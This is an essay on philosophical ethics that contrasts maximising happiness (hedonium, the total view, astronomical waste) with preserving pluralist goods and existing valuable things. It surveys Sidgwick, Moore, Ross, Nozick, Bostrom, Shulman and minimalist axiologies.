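# More happiness, or room for more than happiness: maximalist and preserving values for the future

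## The two orientations and the terms they need

People who think about the very long run disagree about what a good future would contain. Humanity may one day control the energy and matter of many star systems, and hardly anyone objects to using some of it to make lives happy. The disagreement is over the rest. Some people want as much happiness as the resources can produce. Others want the future to have room for other things too, such as knowledge, friendship or wild places, and for valuable things that already exist.

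Two imaginary futures show the difference. Both use the same stars, machines and time. In the bliss future, engineers have turned nearly everything into beings that do nothing but feel wonderful, with no work, learning or relationships. The varied future has cities, sciences, love affairs, music, old forests and some disappointment. Its people are happy, but their total happiness is a small fraction of the bliss future's. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) draw much the same contrast between "happiness machines" and rich lives of striving, understanding and company. They point out that each future looks disastrous to someone who favors the other. If friendship and achievement matter in themselves, the happiness machines lack nearly everything worth having. If conscious experience is all that matters, the rich lives squander resources that could have run happiness machines.

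The *maximalist orientation* is the view that people should increase happiness without limit, so that any resource that could have produced more happiness but didn't is a loss. The *preserving orientation* is the view that the future should keep room for goods other than happiness, for valuable things that already exist, or for both. Neither label is an established term. Philosophers debate the same questions under other names: hedonism against pluralism, promoting against conserving value, and linear against bounded value. The nearest thing to a standard name for a maximalist is "classical utilitarian". According to *Elements and Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, classical utilitarians differ from other utilitarians in accepting both hedonism and the total view of population ethics. The preserving side has no single name, partly because its members hold different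 views.

### Value, wellbeing and hedonium

A thing has *final value* when it is valuable for its own sake and not for what it leads to. Money does not have final value. Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines that you pick up a stranger's $10 bill just as one of yours blows over to the stranger, and neither of you has anything to regret. Pleasure does have final value, on almost anyone's view. Less obviously, an object whose worth comes from its history may have it too. Nebel's example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Even an exact copy would lack the value the dress has because it was hers. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, defended the general point that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things, and not only because of its internal properties. Many of the things people most want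 to keep, such as an old city or a language, seem to be valuable in this way.

*Wellbeing* is a narrower notion, since it covers only what is good for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the three kinds of theory into which accounts of wellbeing are usually divided. Hedonists about wellbeing hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse, so an evening of delight is good for you even if everything you believed that evening was false. Others hold that wellbeing is getting what you want. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, mentions a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. Although the monk is hungry, he is getting what he wants. On an objective list theory, goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty count as well, so a scientist who comes to understand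 something deep is better off even if this doesn't add to her pleasure.

In practice, these accounts rarely lead to different choices today. As Moorhouse and MacAskill observe, money, education and health make people better off on all of them. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of beings could make some that were blissful, with no knowledge or friends, or others that got everything they wanted yet felt very little. The preference account is hard to apply to the dispute between the two orientations, because it favours whichever future gives its inhabitants what they want, and engineers could design inhabitants to want either kind.

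Hedonism about wellbeing is the view that pleasure is the only thing that is good for people. Someone can hold this view and still think that a wilderness nobody visits is worth having, unless they also accept welfarism, the view that wellbeing is the only value there is. The dispute about the future concerns a stronger position, *hedonism* about value, which holds that only pleasant and unpleasant experience has final value. Its rival, *pluralism about value*, holds that several kinds of thing have final value. The two sides agree on a good deal. Writing about wellbeing, Pummer (2017) notes that most pluralists accept that pleasure is good for people but deny that it is the only such good.

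Hedonism by itself gives nobody a reason to fill a galaxy. For that one needs a view about how value adds up across individuals. On the *total view*, a population's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so adding a happy life makes the world better. *Population Ethics*, from the same textbook, writes this as

V = N × Q

where N is the number of individuals and Q is their average wellbeing. A world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 both come to 1,000, and on the total view they are equally good. Compare the average view, on which value is simply Q. A hedonist who held the average view could settle for one ecstatic being and leave the other stars dark. The total view, for its part, is silent on pleasure, and anyone who puts friendship into Q will want to fill space with friends. It takes both ideas to get to the bliss future.

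Someone who accepts both and has a fixed amount of energy will aim for the most pleasure per joule. *Hedonium* is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from given resources. Carl Shulman introduced the word in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient* (2012), on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium. He defined it as computronium (matter arranged for the most efficient possible computing) optimised for pleasure per unit of energy.

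Bostrom (2014) gives some idea of what hedonium might be like. In the book *Superintelligence*, he imagined an artificial intelligence with hedonism as its final goal and described ways it could save computation. It could simulate only reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception, planning and language. It could also model minds coarsely, look up the results of common calculations in a stored table, and let many minds share most of their machinery. Any of these shortcuts might eliminate the pleasure. If the pleasure survived them all, the result would have very little in common with a happy person. According to the entry on hedonium on the discussion forum LessWrong, some people think a universe of hedonium would be a good thing, while others cite it as evidence that their values don't reduce to happiness.

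The Sun puts out many orders of magnitude more energy than life on Earth uses. Shulman estimated that if a galactic civilisation used even a modest share of its resources for hedonium, the pleasures of human and animal life would be a negligible part of the total pleasure. He thought that efficient computers doing anything else would also produce orders of magnitude less pleasure than hedonium. A maximalist who accepts these estimates would conclude that the varied future lacks almost all the value it could have had.

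### Four questions

People who argue about the two futures tend to treat four separate questions as one. The most familiar is which things are good. A hedonist sees the varied future's observatories as a means to enjoyment, and perhaps a poor one, while a pluralist may see them as worth having for their own sake.

Views also differ on whether value has a ceiling. On the total view it has none, and twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good. This is *linear value*, which grows in proportion to the resources used well. Some philosophers prefer a formula such as V = Q × f(N), where f rises more and more slowly towards a limit, so that each further life adds less than the one before. Value that approaches a ceiling is *bounded value*. This formula caps only what numbers can contribute, so a ceiling on total value requires a limit on Q too. Moorhouse and MacAskill define "twice as good"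 in terms of gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if an even chance of the better future or near-term extinction is preferable to getting the lesser one for certain. So if, on reflection, a guaranteed varied future is always at least as good as an even chance of the bliss future or extinction, however big the bliss future gets, then the bliss future is never more than twice as good.

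Whether one may replace a valuable thing with a better one is a separate question. Suppose a sculptor could melt down a fine statue and cast a slightly better one from the bronze. Nebel points out that the "ideal utilitarians" G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, who counted more than pleasure among the goods, seem committed to approving. They even seem committed to ending a loving relationship if that would make way for a somewhat better one. So pluralism about what is good does not by itself protect a particular valuable thing from being replaced by a better one. G. A. Cohen's *value conservatism* would protect the statue, because it holds that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something somewhat better could replace it.

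Nebel argues that pleasure is different, because nobody has a reason to keep a purely sensory pleasure when a slightly better one is available. If pleasant sensations were the only valuable things, there would be nothing to be conservative about.

The last two terms describe ways of responding to value. Promoting a value means doing whatever brings about the most of it overall, while protecting it means respecting it in one's own conduct, even if less of it exists as a result. Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, explains the difference with two kinds of pacifist. One refuses to fight, even if refusing means more violence in the world. The other wants as little violence as possible and would, if necessary, wage a war to end all wars. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War but disagreed about the Second. Pettit calls the stricter attitude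 "instantiating" a value, a term that fits non-violence better than it fits forests or statues. Protecting those means looking after them and not destroying them oneself.

Whether people are hedonists or pluralists doesn't settle whether they promote or protect what they value. Consequentialists, who judge an act by how much good it promotes, can accept goods other than happiness, as Pettit notes in *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*. In the earlier paper, he lists saving uninhabited wildernesses among the things they might promote. Protecting something also differs from refusing replacements for it. A conservative who thinks no new library could make up for an old one would still burn one old library to save five others if she promotes the survival of old libraries, but not if she protects them.

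The same choice applies to humanity itself. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for preventing extinction. One is to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other is that humanity has final value, and sustaining it is the appropriate response to that value. Only the first is also a reason to keep adding happy lives once humanity's survival is secure.

### Three claims under one name

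"Preserving" covers three claims that people can hold separately: that goods other than happiness matter, that there is reason to keep what already exists, and that a future can have enough happiness without having as much as possible.

An ideal utilitarian could accept that goods other than happiness count and still want as much beauty, knowledge and friendship as the universe can support. She would demolish Venice to build a somewhat better city, so people who love Venice have as much reason to fear her as to fear a hedonist.

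Someone might believe only that what exists has a claim to stay. He thinks pleasure is the only thing that is good for anybody, and that more is always better, but he also thinks that the people now alive matter for their own sakes and are not replaceable containers for pleasure. Nebel's version of conservatism is compatible with this position. It ties the reason to preserve a thing to what is good for that thing. Nebel would include artworks and ecosystems, but he allows for a narrower reading on which only people and other sentient beings qualify. On that reading, this person can turn every lifeless galaxy into hedonium, but he will leave the inhabited planets alone until the last inhabitant has lived out her life.

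Someone can also accept only the claim that enough can be enough, such as a hedonist who thinks the value of happiness levels off. She values only happiness for its own sake, but once a few galaxies are full of it, she hardly cares what happens to the others. A satisficing utilitarian thinks more happiness would still be better, but that nobody is obliged to supply it once there is enough. Both belong only loosely to the preserving side, because they don't want anything preserved for its own sake and just have little or no objection when other people preserve things.

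Because the claims are independent, an argument for one may not support the others. Proving that friendship has final value, for example, would not show that existing friendships should be kept rather than replaced by better ones. Similarly, if there were a limit to how much happiness is possible, resources would be left over once it was reached, but this would not show that anything else was worth spending them on.

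### Two disputes that look similar

The disagreement between maximalist and preserving values is separate from the debate over happiness and suffering in the ethics of the far future, because it would remain even if neither future contained any pain. In that debate, Shulman paired hedonium with "dolorium", matter optimised for pain, and proposed distinguishing traditional from negative-leaning hedonists by how much of one they would accept in exchange for the other. His default guess was that a joule could produce as much pleasure as pain. Knutsson replied that this leaves out the cost of creating the hardware, and that hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to make. Both men considered only pleasure and pain, not the worth of things like an observatory or a forest.

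People with different values can still reach the same conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that from some environmentalist and some suffering-focused standpoints, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. An environmentalist who wants this because wild places have final value holds a preserving view, unlike someone who wants it because empty planets contain no pain.

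The dispute over present and future people is also easy to confuse with this one. Many philosophers deny that there is any reason to create people just because they would be happy. *Population Ethics* quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for this view: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Anyone who agrees must give up the usual reason for filling galaxies with bliss, but that doesn't give them a reason to want cities and music there instead. The choice between bliss and other goods also arises within one existing life, for instance if a treatment would make a woman permanently ecstatic but end her interest in her friends and her work. Wanting to keep old things also doesn't mean siding with people now alive, since a value conservative can want to keep a painting that nobody living cares for.

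## The argument for as much happiness as possible

People who want the bliss future can defend it with five premises:

- Happiness has final value.
- Nothing else has final value.
- The happiness of every added being adds to the total.
- It makes no difference where or when the happiness occurs.
- The total has no ceiling.

Suppose also that people should bring about as much value as they can. Then a future civilisation should use nearly all the resources it can reach to produce happiness as efficiently as possible. The rest should go to building, powering and guarding the machinery that produces it.

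One premise of the argument, that nothing but happiness has final value, is about what is good. The others are about how goodness adds up: that adding happy beings makes the world better, that happiness counts the same wherever and whenever it occurs, and that its total value has no upper limit. A maximalist has to defend both kinds of premise, and evidence for one kind is seldom evidence for the other.

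### Pleasure as the only final good

Almost everyone grants that pleasure is good for its own sake. It is harder to show that nothing else is. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023), Rawlette tries to establish both claims through introspection. She imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience, who records colours, sounds and smells but then finds two qualities she can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette concludes that people learn what intrinsic goodness is by feeling it. In her view, someone who had never had a pleasant or unpleasant experience might still want things, but wouldn't understand what it would mean for anything to justify wanting them. She calls this view *analytic hedonism* because it makes pleasure intrinsically good by definition.

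Some of Rawlette's evidence is medical. Patients on morphine, or after certain brain operations, can feel the sensations of an injury without finding them bad, which suggests that the badness is a separate part of the experience. She also describes how the doctor Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. The patients noticed the warning signals but kept damaging their fingers. When Brand tried signals that hurt, they switched the system off. Rawlette takes this to show that people act on a warning only if it feels bad.

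A standard objection to definitions like hers comes from G. E. Moore, who pointed out that "Is pleasure good?" seems a real question in a way that "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. He concluded that "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. A pleasure can be bad overall because of what it leads to or what it reveals about the person enjoying it. She accepts that a torturer's pleasure, taken purely as a feeling, is as good as the equal pleasure of someone nursing an injured bird. In her view, the disposition to enjoy torture is terrible because of the harm it does. But she thinks nobody can coherently say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way.

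That may be right, but it only shows that pleasure is good. If intrinsic goodness meant pleasantness, "friendship is worth having apart from how it feels" would sound just as garbled, but even people who think it false understand it. Rawlette also defines intrinsic value as the value a thing has purely because of its internal properties. The value of Princess Diana's dress comes from its history, so even if Rawlette were right about all intrinsic value, that wouldn't rule out this kind of final value.

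A hedonist therefore needs another way to deal with rival values, and usually explains them as useful habits. Rawlette does this for duties and rights. People can't foresee most consequences, need to predict what others will do, and care most about themselves and those they love, so everyone ends up happier if people generally keep promises, tell the truth and leave each other's property alone. In a society of zealous utilitarians who were always interfering, nobody would have much reason to start a long project. She similarly explains why people want contact with reality and would refuse a lifetime of pleasant illusion by pointing out that someone cut off from the world can't see danger coming.

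These explanations are plausible, and they show that people might come to prize honesty or knowledge even if neither had final value. But a similar explanation applies to pleasure, which presumably evolved because it steered animals towards food and mates. A hedonist will answer that pleasure is different because we feel its goodness directly, whereas we only believe that the other things are good. The argument then depends entirely on introspection again.

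The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued more gradually in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), beginning with the idea that nothing is good out of all relation to a mind. In a passage that Moore quotes in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Sidgwick remarks that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature apart from any possible contemplation of it. He saw that this didn't establish hedonism, since knowledge, for instance, can exist only in minds but isn't a kind of pleasure. So he asked readers to separate such things as knowing a truth from the consciousness that comes with them, and to consider whether what remained was desirable for its own sake. It seemed clear to him that it was not, and he thought a survey of people's ordinary judgments would support him.

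His test has a weakness. Without an astronomer's experience of understanding a galaxy, it is hard to see what good is left, but that doesn't mean the experience would be worth just as much if she had misunderstood the galaxy completely.

### The scale argument

The case for "more" is much stronger, and it also goes back to Sidgwick. He set out the total view in *The Methods of Ethics* and saw that, on this view, a population should keep growing after its average happiness has begun to fall, as long as total happiness still rises.

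Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives that could mean. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, at roughly 10¹³. With advanced technology, a planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer. At those rates, computers around all the stars could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, then each century's delay in colonising the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom gives this as about 10²⁹ lives a second, though dividing 10³⁸ by the number of seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸.

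Bostrom also made a more cautious estimate that excludes simulated minds. If each star supported 10¹⁰ biological people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and every second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. He says the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge.

Even so, he argues that a utilitarian should care far more about whether colonisation happens than about when. Cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is 10 million. As EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* explains, later writers usually use his title to mean the loss from an expansion that fails or goes wrong, rather than from delay. A maximalist would call the varied future a waste in this later sense,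 because its people reach the stars but, in the maximalist's view, use them badly.

But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on hedonism. He says the conclusion still holds if welfare includes meaningful relationships, noble character, self-expression and the appreciation of beauty. He requires only that a person's welfare not count for less because many others are also doing well or because it comes later. He relaxes even these conditions, allowing that part of the good might be diversity, which becomes harder to add to as the population grows, as long as some other significant part keeps adding up. A pluralist can therefore be as dismayed by the unused stars as a hedonist, and the argument gives her no reason to prefer hedonium to cities.

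The claim that place and time make no difference is the least disputed. *Henry Sidgwick*, a profile in an online textbook on utilitarianism, attributes to him the thought that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Rawlette thinks the experience of pain supports this. When she is in pain, it seems to her that anyone who can help stop it should, not just her. People who give extra weight to their own families or generation may disagree, but unless that extra weight is enormous, it will make little difference when 10³⁸ lives are at stake. The claim that value has no ceiling is easier to dispute, because someone who rejects it can accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still not care much about the last few billion galaxies.

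### From human lives to hedonium

Bostrom counted people, or at least minds like theirs. Shulman, in his 2012 post on Reflective Disequilibrium, asked what would change if one counted only pleasure and pain. He noted that efficient computers could run copies of animal nervous systems on much less energy than animals use, and he saw hedonium as a further step in the same direction. He was not urging anyone to build it. He wanted to know how a hedonist should value the colonisation of the galaxy, and his answer was roughly

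value = (expected hedonium × H) − (expected dolorium × D)

where H and D are the pleasure and pain that each yields per joule. EA Forum's *Hedonium* mentions a related word, "utilitronium", which can mean matter optimised for whatever one thinks has value, such as satisfied preferences.

Others have since become advocates. The forum post *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* calls for self-replicating probes that would spread at nearly the speed of light and turn lifeless matter into hedonium. It claims that making this even slightly more likely would do more good than almost anything else a person could work on. The probes would spare any solar system that contained life, partly to calm people's fears and partly in case existence has some meaning beyond total happiness. According to the post, this would sacrifice little happiness, since inhabited systems are probably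 a minute fraction of the universe.

Readers of the post were not persuaded. One wanted a lot of matter to become art, culture and many kinds of conscious being, and refused to hand 99.9999% of the universe to people who only wanted hedonium, but was open to a trade. Another called the plan a bad idea for anyone not extraordinarily confident in their ethics. A third suggested that someone who wanted hedonium should work on human survival and spaceflight for now, because the technology to make it was centuries away at best.

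Many people find hedonium dull. A hedonist can fairly reply that they are probably imagining being bored, and that a bored mind isn't hedonium. So the objection has to be that something would be missing even if nobody in that universe felt its absence.

A more technical doubt is whether pleasure comes in units, as the phrase "pleasure per joule" assumes. Rawlette cites experiments by Michel Cabanac and others in which people rated different pleasures and displeasures on one scale, then tended to choose whatever gave the highest sum. So people can compare their own feelings, at least at ordinary strengths. But Knutsson doubts that we can talk this way about future machines. He asks whether a joule would produce more "fearons" or "pridons", invented units of fear and pride, and says that nobody could begin to answer without knowing what a unit was. One proposal is to count the smallest differences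 in pleasure that someone can notice, but a machine built to produce as many of these as possible might seem to us to be exploiting the measure rather than especially happy. Knutsson's objection is a problem for the idea of the *most efficient* production of happiness, but much less of one for the idea of producing more, because a maximalist with no unit can still prefer two identical happy minds to one.

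### Whether an added happy being makes the world better

Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, disputes the premise that adding beings adds value. He argues that creating a happy being doesn't benefit it, because it is no better off than if it had never existed, and he sees no value in an act that benefits no one. The usual reply is that an act can do good by adding to the welfare in the world, even if it benefits nobody. Analytic hedonism fits well with this reply, because if goodness is a quality of certain feelings, another such feeling adds goodness, whoever has it.

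Bramble considers two arguments for the premise, one of which starts from extinction. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought that losing the last 1% would make a bigger difference than losing the first 99%. Larry Temkin imagined a pill that gives everyone alive 120 wonderful years but leaves no later generations. If taking it would be terrible, the reason seems to be that all the happy people who would have come later would never live.

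Bramble answers by imagining a utopia in the distant future whose people have done all there is to do in art, science and morality. They unanimously and contentedly decide to have no children, and humanity ends. He finds nothing to regret in this, although it prevents just as many happy lives. He also imagines a wand that would create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe that no one could ever visit or contact. It seems to him that someone who chose not to use it would have done nothing bad. In his view, ordinary extinction is sad because it cuts the human story short, and people mistake the sadness for badness. He thinks they make a similar mistake when they feel it is bad to throw out a dead woman's treasured possessions that nobody else wants.

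A maximalist can reply that both of Bramble's cases have irrelevant features that could affect our judgment. The utopians all consent and have finished what they set out to do, and people tend to excuse anyone who merely fails to help strangers. Still, Bramble has shown that extinction can horrify us for a reason other than the number of missing lives. If he is right about that reason, the bliss future ought to seem nearly as sad as extinction, because it would also end the human story.

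The other argument is harder for Bramble to answer. Nearly everyone thinks it is bad to create a being whose life will be pure agony. If misery counts against creating someone, it seems that happiness should count in favour. Bramble agrees that the two cases should be treated alike, so he has to deny that creating the miserable being is bad in itself. He describes a man called Billy, who refuses to wave a "misery wand" for money until he learns that, strictly speaking, it makes nobody worse off, and then cheerfully agrees. Bramble thinks we are appalled by Billy's character, not by any badness in what he does. This is hard to accept, because it would mean that creating a trillion beings in agony was not, in itself, a change for the worse. Other philosophers, including Melinda Roberts and Johann Frick, avoid this conclusion by rejecting the symmetry. They hold that misery counts against creating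 someone but deny that happiness counts in favour.

Either position, if correct, defeats the case for filling empty galaxies with new beings, but maximalism could still apply to people who already exist. Bostrom thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people then alive would survive to use the resources of space, which might expand their minds and extend their lives to billions of subjective years. He saw no clear reason why the benefits must diminish sharply. If they don't, a few billion existing people could make use of an astronomical amount of matter. They would also have more reason to hurry, since they would need to live long enough to enjoy it.

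A further objection to Bramble is that, with numbers as large as Bostrom's, even a small chance that happy beings add value might seem reason enough to create them. Bramble replies that the chance is too low to take into account. But he also says he is by no means sure of his view, and unless he is nearly certain, the chance that he is wrong is still large when multiplied by 10³⁸.

### Whether happiness can make up for suffering

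The five premises are about happiness alone, but real futures will probably contain some pain, so a maximalist needs to weigh pain against pleasure to rank them. Sidgwick said that equal amounts of the two "annihilate each other for purposes of ethical calculation", in a definition quoted in BLTC Research's *Henry Sidgwick*. Ajantaival (2024) disputes this in a book about *minimalist axiologies*, theories of value on which the best possible outcome has none of some bad thing, such as suffering. On these theories, nothing has positive value by itself, and food, company and music are good because they prevent or relieve something bad.

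Ajantaival compares a completely untroubled life with one that contains unbearable agony and a great deal of pleasure that relieves nobody's suffering. If pleasure can always offset pain, the second life is better as long as it contains enough pleasure. Ajantaival finds this hard to believe and suspects that pleasure was never a positive quantity. Lukas Gloor's theory of tranquilism holds that an experience is bad for someone to the extent that they crave a change in it. On this view, an experience without craving can't be improved, so dreamless sleep is as good as bliss.

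Like Rawlette, minimalists argue partly from introspection, but they reach the opposite conclusion. Rawlette looks inward and finds a felt quality of goodness, whereas Ajantaival says that many people find nothing that is the opposite of suffering. What seems to them like a positive feeling may be relief from discomfort or boredom. A hedonist might point to pleasures that answer no need, such as an unexpected smell of jasmine. But minimalists hold that people are rarely if ever completely undisturbed while awake, so there is always something for a pleasure to relieve. More introspection seems unlikely to settle the disagreement. Shulman adds that people have so little experience of very intense pleasure that they may underrate it.

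Some versions of minimalism hold that only experience matters and that acts should be judged only by their outcomes. These versions have the alarming implication that there would be nothing wrong with replacing any world, however happy, with an empty one. Ajantaival accepts that they imply this, but argues that it only amounts to declining to create a set of experiences, which many people don't find repugnant. The book also argues at length against trying to bring about an empty world in practice.

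If minimalism were true, maximalism would be entirely wrong, since a galaxy of hedonium would be no better than a galaxy of rock. The preserving side would gain little, because knowledge and beauty would have no final value either. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a weaker view from the same tradition, the Epicurean idea that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. Someone could accept this limit and still be a maximalist, counting contentment as a positive good and wanting as many contented minds as possible.

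*Pessimism about the Future*, by contrast, grants that pleasure is good but suggests that no amount of it could make up for one hour of severe torture by electric shock. If so, it might be better overall for an asteroid to destroy all life on Earth. The paper claims only that this is at least as reasonable to believe as the optimistic alternative.

The best-known objection uses a series of hour-long pains, which starts with a sore hangnail and gets very slightly worse at each step until it reaches the torture. Somewhere in the series, one extra volt would have to turn a pain that pleasure can outweigh into one that it can't. The paper answers that we can know that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing how many hairs make the difference. Another objection breaks the hour into 3,600 seconds and scatters them through an enormously long and happy life, which would surely still be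 worth living. The paper replies that torture involves dread and humiliation as well as pain, and no one can grasp how bad these are a second at a time. This seems to me the weaker answer, because it explains why the unbroken hour is so bad but doesn't show that the scattered seconds are.

If the pessimistic view is right, the maximalist's total becomes negative, even if the premises about happiness are left unchanged. A single hour of such torture would make the whole future bad, however much hedonium it contained. Between two futures with no torture, or with the same amount, the one with more happiness would still be better. The pessimistic view doesn't favour the varied future either. *Pessimism about the Future* applies the same reasoning to friendship, knowledge, art and natural beauty, and a civilisation of vulnerable people with ordinary lives may be more likely to contain an hour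 of agony than a galaxy of carefully designed machines. The paper even considers probes that would spread through space like a hedonium shockwave, but to destroy life that involves severe suffering rather than to create happiness.

### Whether there would be more pleasure than pain

Someone who thinks pleasure can outweigh pain may still doubt that it will in the future. Shulman was fairly hopeful that it would. If a joule can produce as much pleasure as it can pain, the future is good on balance so long as people make moderately more hedonium than dolorium. He thought even weak benevolence might be enough, as might a few hedonists who chose to turn themselves into hedonium.

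In the comments under his post, a reader called Gwern objected that pain is easier to cause than pleasure, and that far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Shulman replied that these facts reflect how animals evolved. An animal loses much more by dying than it gains from mating once, so natural selection made the pain of a mortal injury stronger than the pleasure of sex. An engineer designing minds from scratch wouldn't have to copy this imbalance.

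Another reader, Hedonic Treader, worried less about engineering than about competition. Civilisations that used their resources for bliss would tend to lose out to those that used them for growth, so there might be little hedonium anywhere. If a powerful group cared about pleasure, its rivals could threaten to create vast amounts of pain unless it gave them what they wanted. The futures with the most hedonium might therefore also have the most dolorium. Someone replied by asking whether threats of extreme pain would really be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about how such civilisations would behave, and it is hard to imagine what evidence there could be.

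A hedonist who expected settling space to bring more pain than pleasure could accept all five premises and still oppose it. But her objection would be to the risk, so if a civilisation already held the galaxy securely and could rule out dolorium, she would want it to build the bliss future.

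## The argument that goods other than happiness count

Pluralists reject the premise that nothing but happiness has final value. They usually attack it by describing two worlds, or two lives, that contain the same amount of happiness but differ in something else, such as knowledge or virtue, and asking which is better. A hedonist has to answer "neither", because hedonism makes the value of a world, V, depend only on the happiness in it, H. If there is even one pair of worlds with

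H(A) = H(B) but V(A) > V(B)

then hedonism is false.

A pair like this doesn't show how much the other good matters. Someone could think that knowledge breaks ties between equally happy worlds but is never worth any loss of happiness. She would be a pluralist but would still fill the galaxy with hedonium. To defend the varied future, a pluralist also needs cases in which the less happy world is better.

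The pair also does not show that the other thing would be good by itself. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, separates two ideas of intrinsic goodness. On the strict idea, which Rawlette also uses, only internal properties count, so the test is whether a universe containing only that state would be good. A looser idea counts whatever share of the world's goodness belongs to the state, even if that share depends on other things. In the looser sense, knowledge could add value to a happy life but be worthless in a mind that feels nothing.

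### Worlds with equal happiness

In *Hedonism*, Moore asks readers to imagine two worlds that contain no happiness and that nobody will ever see. One combines everything they most admire on Earth, such as mountains, sunsets and stars, in perfect proportion. The other is a heap of filth. Moore thinks it is still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could achieve nothing better. He was answering Sidgwick, who had denied that it could be rational to aim at beauty that nobody would see.

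The trouble with this case is that readers have to picture the unseen worlds to compare them, and the heap is disgusting to picture. Moore admitted that the case was extreme and that any real choice would offer something better to pursue than mere beauty. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, he called certain states of consciousness by far the most valuable things we know, chiefly affection and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. Nine years later, he thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling, and perhaps some pleasure, which would rule out the unseen beautiful world.

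This retreat helps hedonists less than one might expect. Suppose that every good thing must include some pleasure. It is tempting to conclude that the pleasure supplies all the value, since nothing of value remains without it. But Moore pointed out that this assumes the value of a whole is the sum of the values its parts would have alone. Let A be pleasure and B an understanding of *King Lear*, and suppose B would be worth nothing in a mind that felt nothing. The pleasure and the understanding together could still be worth more than the pleasure alone:

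V(A and B together) > V(A) + V(B)

Moore called wholes of this kind organic unities. He compared a drunkard who takes intense pleasure in breaking crockery with someone who grasps everything exquisite in the play. If the two feel equal pleasure, a hedonist must say their states of mind are equally worth having.

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross imagined two worlds with equal pleasure, one where everybody is thoroughly virtuous and one where everybody is vicious. He thought the virtuous world was plainly better. A hedonist may object that the worlds couldn't be equally happy, because virtuous people treat one another well. Ross answered that much pleasure and pain has natural causes, so we can suppose that the virtuous world suffers more disease. To argue that justice also counts, he compared two worlds with the same totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous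 are happy and the vicious are miserable, while in the other it is the reverse.

Ross's final list had four goods: virtue, pleasure, the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, and knowledge. He could find nothing else good in itself, except combinations of these. His list therefore doesn't include Moore's unseen mountains as a separate good.

Roger Crisp's case differs because the happiness is not equal. In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), he imagines a soul in heaven choosing between two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be cheerful, successful and popular and will die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn, the angel in charge offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life contains h units of pleasure and the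 oyster enjoys e units a year, the oyster's total exceeds Haydn's after h/e years, but most people would still choose Haydn.

Because the oyster has more pleasure in total, a preference for Haydn supports the varied future more strongly than it would if the two lives had equal pleasure. But the difference also gives hedonists more possible replies. Crisp, who has defended hedonism himself, knew of John Stuart Mill's view that some pleasures are higher in quality than others. Hedonists could also say that mild pleasures add up to a limited value however long they last. Both replies keep pleasure as the only good but give up the simple sum that makes hedonium attractive. A maximalist who keeps the sum can point out that hedonium is supposed to be ecstatic, whereas the oyster is only comfortable. People who would refuse a million years of mild comfort may be less sure about refusing ecstasy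 for that long.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines that neuropsychologists can give you any experience you want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing it is all real. He expected most people to refuse, and suggested three reasons. We want to do things as well as experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality that people haven't made. In the 1974 version, you enter the tank for two years at a time, while in a 1989 version you stay for the rest of your life and forget having entered, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

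If only experience mattered to people, they should accept the better experiences offered by Nozick's experience machine. Nozick inferred from their refusal that something else matters to them. But people might refuse because they distrust the machine, have children to look after or simply dislike change. The case also leaves open whether the user would be alone in the simulated world. Two people who met in a shared simulation could be real friends, so someone who refuses may be objecting to the solitude rather than the illusion.

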